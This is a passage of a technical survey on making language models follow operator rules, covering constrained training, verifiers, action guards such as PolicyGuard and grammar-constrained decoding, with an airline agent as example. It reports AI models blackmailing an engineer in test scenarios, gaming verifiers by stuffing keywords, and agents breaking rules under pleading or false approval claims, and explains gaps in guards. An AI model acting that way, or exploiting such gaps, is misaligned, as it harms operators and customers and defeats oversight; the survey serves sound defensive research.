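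CITA, the method that Wanaskar, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Switchable LLM Alignment via CITA*, propose, puts the rule in the prompt. Each training example has an instruction I, a request X, a preferred answer Y⁺ and a worse answer Y⁻. Which answer is preferred depends on I, so the same request can appear with opposite preferences under different instructions. The loss is the average of

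−log σ(β[log π(Y⁺|I, X) − log π(Y⁻|I, X)]) + λ · KL(π, π₀)

The first term is the DPO loss without its reference model, and the second is the KL penalty used in RLHF, with the starting model π₀ as the reference. Wanaskar and colleagues argue that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into one fixed way of behaving when it is trained on many different instructions.

The reported "instruction-alignment efficiency" on Llama 3.1 8B is 86.7% for CITA, 56.1% for DPO and 36.1% for GRPO. These scores measure how each method compared with the other three, not how often it followed an instruction. Giving the best of the four methods 100% on each of five tests and the worst 10%, then averaging, reproduces all the reported figures to within half a point. DPO with instructions in its training data responded more strongly than CITA on two of the five tests.

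CITA was far from reliable control in the length test. One instruction asked for at most 50 words and the other for at least 200, so the long answers should have been at least four times as long as the short ones. Wanaskar and colleagues measured a ratio of 1.14. If the short answers averaged 50 words, the long ones averaged only 57. DPO's ratio was about the same, at 1.12. CITA's training examples have the right form for teaching context-dependent constraints, but the trained model hardly changed the length of its answers when the length instruction changed.

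### When training resembles the test

In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a problem with ethical behaviour similar to the overfitting on IFEval. They studied scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which it behaved well. This only lowered its misbehaviour rate on the test from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%, and using a larger set of these answers lowered it to about 1%.

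However, training on scenarios like the test did not improve results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer overall. Training on a different dataset, in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas, produced the same improvement on the test with one twenty-eighth of the data, and better results on an audit covering a wider range of behaviour.

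These experiments did not involve explicit constraints. A model can infer from general principles that blackmail is wrong, but not that an airline has a 72-hour cancellation limit. It could perhaps learn the general principle that it should follow an operator's rules, and why. To check, a developer would need to test the model on rules unlike those used in training.

### The cost on ordinary requests

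Training a model on constraints can make it worse at requests without them. After RLVR, Pyatkin and colleagues' Tülu model fell from a 33.5% to a 21.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Its scores on tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by less than three points, so the damage was mostly to its open-ended answers.

In one example, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The answer had to contain at least 972 words, include four keywords, use the word "interview" at least five times and highlight at least six passages. The model repeated the keywords in bold type over and over, which satisfied the verifiers but did not answer the question.

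To discourage such answers, Pyatkin and colleagues added a score S from an ordinary preference reward model to the verifiers' reward V. The combined reward F is

- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > α
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ α
- V if V ≤ 0

They set α to 7, which was about the reward model's average score. If a prompt has one constraint worth one point, a good compliant answer scores 2, a poor compliant one 0.5 and a violation 0, so any compliant answer scores higher than a violation.

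When a prompt has several constraints, rewarding the model for each one it meets may not make it follow them all. Suppose each constraint met adds one point to the answer's quality score. A poor answer with a quality score of -0.5 that meets all three constraints earns 2.5, but a good answer with a quality score of 1 that meets only two earns 3. The model therefore earns more by breaking a rule to improve the answer. If that rule is an airline's ban on changing basic-economy tickets, the operator would not want the model to break it for a better answer. To prevent this, the developer could make each constraint worth more than 1.5 points, or give the bonus only to answers that meet every constraint.

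The table shows what the mixed reward recovered and what it gave up.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After RLVR with verifiers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After RLVR with the mixed reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The mixed reward restored most of the lost quality, but the model kept only about half of its gain on IFEval and a quarter of its gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe its compliance as slightly lower, which understates the loss on unfamiliar constraints. Some of that loss may come from the run's different settings, since it used 1,100 training steps instead of about 2,000 and eight answers per prompt instead of 16.

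Training on checked compliance does not always lower the quality of the rest of the answer. VerIF raised the AlpacaEval score of Tülu 3 8B from 7.9% to 22.0%, but it started from a version that had not had preference training and so had little quality to lose. On a second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the score fell from 16.6% to 15.5%. STAIF's two-stage training raised Tülu's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, from 6.3 to 7.1 out of 10. STAIF used preference training on soft constraints before training with verifiers, and VerIF had a model judge the content as well as the form. Either may have helped preserve the quality of the rest of the answer.

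### The cost of adding a constraint

A constraint can lower the quality of an answer even when it rules out no good answers. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested such constraints in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*. They gave a model tasks, kept the ones it solved, and extracted constraints from each correct answer, such as its length, a keyword or the method it used. They then gave the model the same tasks with those constraints added. The model could have succeeded by repeating its first answer, which already met the constraints.

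Their measure, SustainScore, is the share of these tasks that the model still solves:

SustainScore = average of J(M(x + C)) over tasks x with J(M(x)) = 1

Here M(x) is the model's answer to task x, J is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and C is the set of extracted constraints, normally one from each of five types.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average of 21 models, 91.4% across mathematics, questions that require several facts, and programming. GPT-4.1 mini scored 76.3%. On programming it kept only 50.8% of its successes, although it met 90.9% of the constraints in IFEval. In a separate test on mathematics, eight models met more than 94% of keyword constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. Many of the wrong answers would have passed an IFEval-style test.

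Part of the loss would have occurred without any constraints, because a model that solves a problem once may fail it on a second try. As a control, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to match the length of the constrained versions. Six models still solved 93% to 98% of the reworded problems, compared with 87% to 91% of the constrained ones. The constraints themselves therefore lowered mathematics scores by about 3 to 8 percentage points. The losses on programming were often much larger, but the control did not cover programming.

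Models also attended more to the words of the constraints in failed answers than in successful ones, especially near the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that constraints distract a model from the task. The direction of cause is unclear, because a model that has already lost track of a problem might then attend more to the constraints.

Very simple bans can make answers much less informative. Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026, *One Token Away from Collapse*) asked models to explain topics or give advice while avoiding, for example, commas, bullet points or the word "the". Judging models compared each answer with one written without the ban. With GPT-4o as the judge, comprehensiveness ratings fell by 17% to 48% across seven models. Human raters found losses of similar size on the three models they assessed. The restricted answers were shorter and, on average, kept only half of the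 factual claims in the unrestricted ones.

The models could usually have written better answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write an answer freely and then rewrite it under the ban. The rewritten answer was 96% as long as the original, compared with 49% when the model had to follow the ban from the start. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewriting raised the figure from 13% to 59%. The researchers conclude that the models plan a shorter answer as soon as they read the ban.

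They attribute the problem to instruction tuning because the ratings of three base models changed by only +7% to −11% under the same bans. That comparison is less conclusive because the base models' ratings had less room to fall. Their unrestricted answers scored about 6 out of 10, while the instruction-tuned models' scored 8 to 9. The seven instruction-tuned models are also small or old by late-2026 standards. However, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 lost more than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, so size alone did not solve the problem.

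Constraints that companies use had similar effects. An instruction to leave out opening phrases such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen2.5-7B's average answer from 448 words to 113, although it did not limit the length or content of the rest. Instructions to use a professional tone or cautious legal language also made answers less comprehensive.

Developers may overlook this loss if they score each answer separately. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same judge's ratings showed a 3.5% drop in quality when it rated answers one at a time and a 23.4% drop in comprehensiveness when it compared the two versions side by side. A short answer can seem complete when the judge has no fuller one to compare it with. The reward model in the mixed reward also scores answers one at a time, so it may detect an answer made of repeated keywords but miss a fluent, compliant one that is half as informative.

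## Training under a limit on violations

The mixed reward that Pyatkin and colleagues used combines compliance with other qualities, and the developer has to guess how much to penalize a broken rule. In constrained optimization, the developer instead sets the highest acceptable violation rate, and training finds the penalty that achieves it.

Let v(x, y) = 1 − c(x, y), which is 1 if answer y breaks the rule and 0 if it keeps it. The aim is to find the policy π that maximizes J(π), the usual RLHF objective of average reward minus the KL penalty, subject to

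V(π) ≤ ε

where V(π) is the average of v, or the violation rate, and ε is the limit. The Lagrangian turns the limit into a price λ ≥ 0 for each violation:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(V(π) − ε)

Training alternates between two steps. The first improves π while λ stays fixed, which is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λv. The second updates the price:

λ_new = max(0, λ + η(V(π) − ε))

Here η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the violation rate is above the limit and falls while the rate is below it. *CSPO* (2026) calls this the canonical first-order method for reinforcement learning under a constraint.

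Subtracting the penalty λ from the reward of every violating answer adds λ to Δ, so by the earlier odds formula, training multiplies the odds of a violation by exp(−(Δ + λ)/β). In the earlier example, the reference model breaks the rule 20% of the time, β is 0.1, and raters slightly prefer violations, so Δ = −0.1. Suppose the limit is 10%, η is 1, and the model reaches its optimum before each update to λ.

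| λ | Violation rate at that price | Next change in λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.5% | +0.30 |
| 0.30 | 3.1% | −0.07 |
| 0.24 | 6.0% | −0.04 |
| 0.20 | 8.7% | −0.01 |

The penalty approaches 0.18, where the violation rate is exactly 10%. With a limit of 1%, it would settle at 0.42. Developers often update the penalty after every batch instead of waiting for the model to adjust to the current penalty, and the penalty and the model can then fail to settle. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes a modified update to address this.

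Once λ has settled, it is an ordinary weight in the reward. A developer who had known to set it to 0.18 could have done so from the start. The method removes the need to guess the weight, but it doesn't give the rule priority over the other merits of an answer.

The developer also has to limit the right quantity. *LACONIC* (2026) applies the same kind of update to the length of responses. A limit of 80 words on the average length would allow half of the airline's messages to have 140 words if the other half had 20, so the airline would need to limit the share of messages that exceed 80 words.

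### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the method to language models in *Safe RLHF*. Their crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. One model learned a reward from the helpfulness rankings. Another learned a cost from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, with harmful answers above zero and safe ones below.

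Dai and colleagues started with the goal of keeping the cost of every answer to every prompt at or below zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for all possible answers, so they limited the average cost instead.

Three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to crowdworkers' labels. The later rounds also added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the limit may not explain the whole drop. Dai and colleagues compared one round of training under the limit with training at seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. The weight reached at the end of training under the limit could also have been used as a fixed weight, so the advantage probably came from changing the weight during training, or from a good value that lay between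 the seven they tried.

The limit applies to the learned cost, which can be wrong. The cost models in the three rounds correctly classified 85% to 96% of answers as safe or unsafe. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF's cost model for reacting more to trigger keywords than to an answer's meaning. Code can replace the cost model only for hard constraints.

### A theorem about the average

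Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, examine whether such training can find the best policy within the limit. If a policy could be any probability distribution over answers, the problem would be convex, and training with the right penalty on violations would produce the best policy. But a real model can represent only the distributions that its parameters allow, which makes the problem nonconvex. Their method, CAID, alternates penalty updates with rounds of ordinary preference training.

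Their theorem compares the resulting policy with the ideal one. For a single limit, the average violation score of the two policies differs by at most

2√(K(M + β + Mλ)ν)

M is the largest absolute value of any score, K depends on how the violation rate responds to the penalty weight, and λ is the final value of that weight. The last term, ν, measures how closely the model's parameters can reproduce an arbitrary distribution over answers.

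The theorem assumes that some policy can keep the violation rate strictly below the limit. This can fail when rules conflict. If 5% of conversations have no compliant answer, no policy can get below 5%, so under a 1% limit the penalty on violations will keep rising and eventually outweigh the rest of the reward. The theorem also assumes that the violation rate keeps responding to the penalty near the optimum, and that each round of training finds the best parameters for the current penalty. An appendix relaxes the last assumption.

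Zhang and colleagues argue that ν should be small for large models, but they do not measure it, and the bound depends on its square root, so even a small value matters. With M = 1, β = 0.1, λ = 0.42 and a favourable K of 1, a gap of one in 10,000 gives a bound of about 2.5 percentage points, more than the airline's 1% allowance. The theorem gives good reason to think the method targets the right policy, but it does not give an operator a usable bound.

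Zhang and colleagues set targets of 3 to 9 points for improving the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model. CAID came close to each target, while an earlier method that sets the weight on safety only once fell short of low targets and overshot high ones. A second experiment set minimum improvements for both harmlessness and humour, in 14 combinations. The model generally met the minimums. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 points when both minimums were 0.2 and fell by 0.02 when both were 1.0. The test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so these results show that average improvements carry over to similar prompts.

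### Violations concentrated in a few contexts

A model can meet a 1% limit on its average violation rate even if it always violates the constraint on 1% of prompts, provided it never does so on the rest. Training under an average limit can produce such a model.

Suppose that in 1% of the airline's conversations, a customer pleads for a change to a basic-economy ticket. The reference model gives in 20% of the time, and giving in earns 1 point more reward than refusing. In the other 99%, the reference model breaks the rule by mistake 1% of the time, and the reward is the same either way. With β = 0.1 and an overall violation limit of 1%, the penalty per violation settles at about 0.43. The trained model then breaks the rule in about 0.01% of ordinary conversations and 99% of the pleading ones.

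Each violation subtracts 0.43 points, but giving in to a pleading customer adds 1, so giving in still raises the score. This policy is the correct solution to the constrained problem, but it breaks the ticket rule in exactly the cases the rule was written for.

Lowering the limit helps, but a lower limit takes more testing to confirm. If the overall violation rate is at most ε, a group that makes up a share s of the traffic can have a rate of at most ε/s. Keeping the pleading customers' rate below 1% would require an overall limit of 0.01%, and confirming that by testing would take about 30,000 conversations without a violation.

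Setting a separate limit for the group is more direct. In this example, a penalty of 1.32 for the pleading conversations and zero for the others would bring both groups to 1%. CAID allows several limits at once. But somebody has to identify the group in advance, and its average can meet the limit even if the agent always fails in a smaller group within it.

### Limits on each answer and on the worst answers

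Averaging a graded cost lets safe answers offset unsafe ones, another problem, which *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls "safety compensation". If one answer has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero although the second answer is unsafe. In one of the paper's experiments, a model met the average limit while nearly half of its answers were unsafe, and further training under that limit did not make it safer.

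The RePO method counts only costs above zero, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the cost model rated 96.1% of answers safe after RePO and 90.6% after Safe RLHF. GPT-4 rated 72.0% and 51.2% safe, respectively, on a largely different set of prompts. RePO scored higher in both evaluations, but they gave very different estimates of how safe its answers were.

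Peng, Guo and colleagues prove that penalizing only unsafe answers, with no upper limit on the penalty weight, is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. As with banned words, however, training alone never reduces the chance of an unsafe answer to zero, so the weight keeps rising. In practice they cap it, which leaves a heavy penalty and no guarantee for each prompt. For an explicit constraint, the method does little more than set ε to zero, because v is never negative and compliant answers already cannot offset a violation.

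Other methods concentrate on the worst outcomes. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes replacing the overall average reward with conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction α of answers. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proposes RAD, which compares the whole distribution of costs with the reference model's and can give high costs extra weight.

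When RAD used weights based on CVaR, the cost model rated 97% of its answers safe, against 93% for Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of attack prompts not used in training, GPT-4o mini judged this version less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%. Results varied between training runs by more than this 3.7-point difference.

These measures are useful when some violations are much worse than others, such as a forbidden refund of $5,000 instead of $5. When violations are yes or no, a developer can't use them to tell whether the violations are concentrated in certain contexts. If the violation rate is p, the average over the worst fraction α of answers (the CVaR) is p/α, up to a maximum of 1. A rate of 1% gives a CVaR of 20% at α = 5%, whether the violations are scattered or all involve the same kind of customer. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to estimate the violation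 rate in each context from several answers, and then average those rates over the worst contexts.

### Testing the limit on held-out prompts

A bound with stated confidence, the second of the four meanings of "guarantee", is what Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set out to provide. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains the model on the others. During training it adds a safety margin to the average cost, so that the model is likely to pass the later test. It then has the model answer the m held-out prompts and computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

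U = sample mean + t × (sample standard deviation)/√m

The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on δ, the accepted chance of a false bound. If U exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. The proof shows that the probability of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most δ.

The guarantee comes entirely from the test, so it doesn't depend on how the developer trained the model. It requires a roughly normal sample mean and independent held-out prompts from the same distribution as the prompts in use. If scores are bounded, a different inequality can replace the normality assumption. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer keeps retraining and retesting on the same prompts until a model passes.

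Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues ran 30 trials with δ = 0.1 on a small model and observed no failures. Every candidate passed its test, so the trials include no case of the test rejecting an unsafe model.

The bound still applies to the average violation rate across conversations. Suppose the airline tests its agent on 4,000 conversations and wants 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1%. The agent passes with up to 30 violations. If 40 of the conversations involve a customer pleading for a forbidden change, all 30 violations could be among them, and the agent would pass despite giving in to three-quarters of those customers.

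### Putting the rule in the prompt

Safe RLHF and its variants limit harms that the developer knows about during training, so their constraints don't include a rule that an airline writes later. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) proposes a function that translates a rule's text into a cost, which training can then limit. Its tests were only a proof of concept, mainly in a text-based navigation game with moving danger zones.

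*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) matches the airline's needs more closely. Its training prompts contain varied system prompts, half of which conflict with the user's request. A judging model scores each answer from 0 to 1 for compliance with the system prompt, and separately for usefulness to the user. Training maximizes usefulness while keeping average compliance at 0.7 or above.

Training under the limit balanced compliance and usefulness better than training on either score alone. On conflicting prompts, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.85 for compliance and 0.21 for usefulness when trained on compliance alone. Training on usefulness alone gave 0.50 for compliance and 0.66 for usefulness, while HIPO gave 0.70 and 0.56. However, a threshold of 0.7 on a graded score is far from a 1% violation rate, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint holds only in expectation.

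Phi-3, one of the five models, met the limit on average but missed it on prompts where the system prompt and the user disagreed. It scored 0.68 on these conflicting prompts and 0.74 on compatible ones.

HIPO compares answers within a group, as GRPO does, and then multiplies the result by λ. If every answer to a prompt breaks the rule equally badly, the comparison shows no difference, so no value of λ can make the model learn to follow the rule from that prompt. The method is therefore weakest when violations are concentrated in prompts where the model always fails.

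When the rules are in the prompt, the limit applies to an average over the kinds of rule in the training data. It might not hold for a new kind, since most of GRPO's advantage over DPO was on familiar constraints. Chen and colleagues ran a small test of transfer by adding a safety-oriented system prompt before a set of attacks. The prompt reduced the attacks' success rate from 48% to 31% in the original Qwen3-1.7B and from 42% to 23% in the HIPO-trained version. Fewer attacks succeeded against the trained model with or without the prompt, but the prompt's effect was only slightly larger after training, a reduction of 19 percentage points compared with 17 before.

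## Reasoning about the rules and checking the output at run time

The training methods described so far shape a model before the airline receives it, but an operator like the airline can also act while the model is working. It can have the model reason about the rules first, check several drafts of an answer, have a second model check each action, or block forbidden text token by token. None of these methods changes the model's parameters, so the airline can apply them to a new rule the same day it writes the rule. Reasoning gives the weakest guarantee that the model will follow the rules.

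### Reasoning before answering

ALIGN3, which Zhang and colleagues proposed alongside SpecBench, inserts the operator's rules into a model's reasoning in three passes:

1. The model reasons about the request with the behavioural rules in view and plans the most helpful answer it can.
2. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software adds the safety rules, and the model revises its plan to remove any risks.
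3. Before answering, the model audits the plan against all the rules and fills any gaps.

For a bedtime story, the first pass might produce a plot with a moral. The second might remove a scene where a child plays with matches, and the third would check that the story still has its moral. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. "Longer reasoning" means that the software made the model keep thinking without giving it the rules in stages.

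| Qwen3-14B | Answers that break no safety rule | Behavioural rules met | Combined score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 64.3% | 70.6% | 51.0% | 946 |
| Ordinary reasoning | 70.0% | 73.8% | 57.3% | 1,550 |
| Longer reasoning | 70.1% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 1,837 |
| ALIGN3 | 76.4% | 74.8% | 62.9% | 1,832 |

Ordinary reasoning accounts for slightly more than half of the 11.9-point gain. Longer reasoning used as many tokens as ALIGN3 but added nothing, so the content of the reasoning mattered more than its length. With ALIGN3, the model still broke a safety rule in 23.6% of its answers, though two-thirds of the prompts were meant to provoke violations.

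Reasoning can also make compliance worse. It improved the safety scores of Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, but lowered those of the two smallest, from 56.5% to 52.8% and from 55.3% to 52.6%. Zhang and colleagues also had models revise their own answers 15 times. This raised Qwen3-14B's combined score by 7 points but lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's from 44.5% to 35.2%. They suggest that the weaker model wrote poor revisions and had no outside signal to correct it.

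A model trained to reason may also have lost some of its earlier compliance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B learned to reason from another model's output and scored 35.0%, well below Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares its base model. Switching off its reasoning barely changed the score (36.0%), so the training is a more likely cause than the reasoning. ALIGN3 raised the score to 42.8%, still slightly below the Instruct model's.

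Nothing outside the model enforces the conclusion it reaches. As Hermes-4 showed, a model can reason correctly and still break the rule.

### Sampling several answers and checking them

A verifier can provide the outside check. The software runs the verifier on each answer the model writes and sends the answer if it passes. If it fails, the model tries again, up to a limit of N attempts. Suppose the model complies 80% of the time, its attempts are independent, and the verifier makes no mistakes. Then the probability that four attempts all fail is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. In those cases the software has no compliant answer to send, but it can pass the conversation to an employee, so the customer still doesn't receive a violation.

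Real attempts are rarely independent. Let f(x) be the chance that the model breaks the rule in context x. The chance that all N attempts fail is the average of f(x)ᴺ over contexts, which equals 0.2ᴺ only if every context is equally difficult. Suppose the model always fails on 10% of requests and fails one time in nine on the rest. It still complies 80% of the time overall, but all four attempts fail on about 10% of requests. That is about 60 times as often as if the attempts were independent, and further attempts would hardly lower the rate.

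Using different models reduces this problem but does not remove it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) took a majority vote on the outputs of five programs written for the same task. Average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The programs often failed on the same inputs, and failures that looked different often came from the same fault.

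An imperfect verifier causes a different problem. Suppose it accepts every compliant answer but also wrongly accepts a share a of violating ones. The share of sent answers that break the rule is then

0.2a / (0.2a + 0.8)

With a = 10%, this is 2.4%. The formula does not include N, so more attempts cannot lower the figure. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, by Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), established this limit for programs checked by unit tests. They found that the best number of attempts was often below ten, because beyond that the harm from wrongly accepted programs outweighed the benefit of finding more correct ones.

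The two problems can also combine. When the model always breaks the rule on a request, any answer the same verifier accepts is an error, and sampling more answers gives it more chances to make one. If its errors are independent, the verifier has a 34% chance of accepting at least one of four violating answers and an 88% chance of accepting at least one of 20.

Code can check a word limit without error, but models that judge compliance are much less reliable. *Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) tested six open models on 225 requests to a company's AI system. The models had to decide whether each request complied with nine policies and, if it did not, name the policy it broke. A 120-billion-parameter model scored highest, with 55.1% correct, but it flagged nearly half of the compliant requests as violations. A 1-billion-parameter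 model scored 53.3%, but only because it passed almost every request, and it named the right policy for about 2% of the violations.

Those models judged customers' requests, not agents' answers, and stronger commercial models may do better. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass if the judges miss the same errors. It also reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, so a verifier that works well with one agent may need retesting when the airline switches to a stronger one.

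### A second model that checks each action

An agent's mistakes matter most when it changes something. PolicyGuard, which Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, tested on τ²-bench, therefore places a second model between the agent and the functions that alter data:

1. Before deployment, a language model turns the company's policy into a checklist for each such function.
2. When the agent proposes a call that would change data, the software holds it. Calls that only read data go straight through.
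3. The verifier reads the whole conversation, the policy and the checklist, and marks each requirement as met or not met.
4. If the call complies, the software executes it. Otherwise it blocks the call and tells the agent what is missing, for example that the customer has not yet confirmed the new flight.

The table shows how many of the 50 airline tasks each agent completed in all four attempts, without and with PolicyGuard. In each case the verifier was the same model as the agent.

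| Agent | All 50 tasks | 24 tasks that require a refusal | 26 tasks that require a permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23 → 29 | 18 → 24 | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36 → 39 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 → 30 | 18 → 24 | 6 → 6 |

Pass^4 rose by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, the whole gain came from refusals, and both agents still reliably completed fewer than a quarter of the permitted changes. A second model can stop a forbidden change more easily than it can make an agent carry out a permitted one correctly.

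When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own pending calls with the same policy and checklist, pass^4 rose by only 4 points. The benefit of a separate verifier therefore seems to come from more than the extra reasoning, although Kang and colleagues tried self-review with only one model.

The verifier needs the conversation as well as the proposed call. Suppose the agent proposes to move a customer to the Tuesday flight. The call is identical whether or not the customer has agreed, so a guard that sees only the call must treat both cases alike. Kang and colleagues express this as a theorem. Let p be the probability that a call complies, given the whole history. If a guard predicts compliance from the call alone, its lowest possible average squared error is

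average of p(1 − p) + average of Var(p | call)

The first term is the error that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by not seeing that history. If half of the identical Tuesday calls follow a confirmation, p is 1 for those and 0 for the rest, so the first term is 0 and the second is 0.25. A guard that always predicted 50% would have the same error.

This affects much of the airline's policy, since 29 of 43 requirements in the simulated version depend on the dialogue or on earlier function calls. When Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from a version of the verifier that used only the policy text, the agent completed none of the permitted changes in 104 runs. ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks calls with generated code, also had no access to the conversation in this test. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it produced perfect refusals but cut the number of permitted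 changes the agent reliably completed from 13 to 5.

The perfect refusal scores do not guarantee that the agents will never fail. Each agent passed all 96 runs, which would put its failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence if the runs were independent. But they may not be, because they consist of four attempts at each of 24 tasks. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that testers have to justify the assumption of independence, and that running more tests does not justify it. If the four attempts at each task count as only one, the bound rises to about 12%.

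GPT-5.4 with PolicyGuard was also less reliable when users falsely claimed a supervisor's approval. It refused correctly in all four attempts on 21 of the 24 tasks, down from all 24. The verifier also doesn't check what the agent says, so an agent could promise a forbidden refund without triggering it.

### Steps that a check on actions misses

A check on actions can catch only violations that involve an action that triggers it. Some rules require the agent to do something, and an agent that omits the step makes no call for the verifier to inspect. In τ²-bench's telecoms tasks, for example, the agent must diagnose a fault before telling the customer which phone settings to change. The customer makes those changes on their own phone, so an agent that skips the diagnosis may never propose a change that PolicyGuard could block.

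A later check can sometimes repair an omission. If the airline's agent doesn't ask for confirmation, PolicyGuard can block the change until the agent has asked. But a check can also come too late. If the policy requires the agent to mention a free alternative before the customer agrees to pay for a change, and the agent doesn't mention it, the customer has already decided without that information by the time the agent proposes the change.

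*POLICYGUIDE*, a second paper by Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), makes this precise. A conversation is valid so far if the agent can still finish it in line with the policy, and a first deviation is the step that makes this impossible. Suppose a verifier never errs and the agent cannot override it. The paper proves that this verifier keeps every conversation valid if and only if it runs before every possible first deviation. It blocks each first deviation it checks, but the agent may take any that it doesn't check. A verifier that runs only when the agent proposes to change data therefore gives a complete guarantee only if every possible first deviation is such a proposal.

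PolicyGuide therefore follows the whole procedure:

1. Before deployment, a language model turns the policy into a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as identifying the customer or obtaining consent. The researchers checked each graph by hand.
2. After each message from the customer, a verifier starts at the last recorded position in the graph and checks whether the conversation satisfies each node.
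3. It stops at the first step still missing and tells the agent to do that next.
4. Ordinary code stores the new position, so the system does not rely on the model to remember it.

The table compares pass^4 with GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier.

| Domain | No verifier | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Retail | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Telecoms | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
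| Mean | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

Most of the increase in the mean comes from telecoms, where 54% of the policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with about 5% in the airline policy. The retail gain was not statistically significant.

The benchmark scores only results, so two of the researchers wrote separate rules for the order of steps and applied them to 160 telecoms runs per system. The agent reached the right result by the right procedure in 17.5% of runs without a verifier, 13.1% with PolicyGuard and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Checking actions therefore did not measurably improve procedure, and even with the full workflow, 44% of runs still had a wrong result or a missed step.

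Giving the agent the written procedure was not enough without the verifier. When Kang and colleagues put the same graph in the agent's prompt and removed the verifier, pass^4 on a 40-task telecoms test rose only from 0.25 to 0.33, compared with 0.68 for the full system. On a similar retail test, pass^4 fell from 0.58 to 0.35.

PolicyGuide is also less strict than the verifier in the theorem. Most of its output is advice that the agent can ignore. The software removes the first unauthorized change after each customer message, but the change goes through if the agent immediately tries again. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 refused reliably on 22 of the 24 airline tasks with PolicyGuide and on all 24 with PolicyGuard. An operator could combine the workflow's guidance with a check that blocks every unauthorized call. But a language model would still give the verdicts, and the guidance alone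 costs about $0.40 per conversation.

### Blocking forbidden tokens

Constrained decoding does not rely on a model's judgement. The operator writes a grammar, a set of formal rules that defines every permitted output. At each step, a program called a parser reads the text so far and works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest:

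q(t | text so far) = p(t | text so far) / (sum of p over the permitted tokens)

Here p is the model's own probability for a permitted token t. The mask makes a forbidden token impossible, which training does not. According to *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), the main difficulty in building the parser is that a model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. For example, a model may write "refund" as "ref" and "und".

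Suppose the airline's agent must record each refund request as either "refund denied" or "ask staff", because only employees may approve refunds. The software generates the record in two steps:

1. The model gives "refund" a probability of 60%, "ask" 30% and "sorry" 10%. No permitted output starts with "sorry", so the mask removes it, leaving "refund" with 67% and "ask" with 33%.
2. After "refund", the model gives "approved" 99% and "denied" 1%. The mask removes "approved", leaving "denied" with 100%. After "ask", the model always writes "staff".

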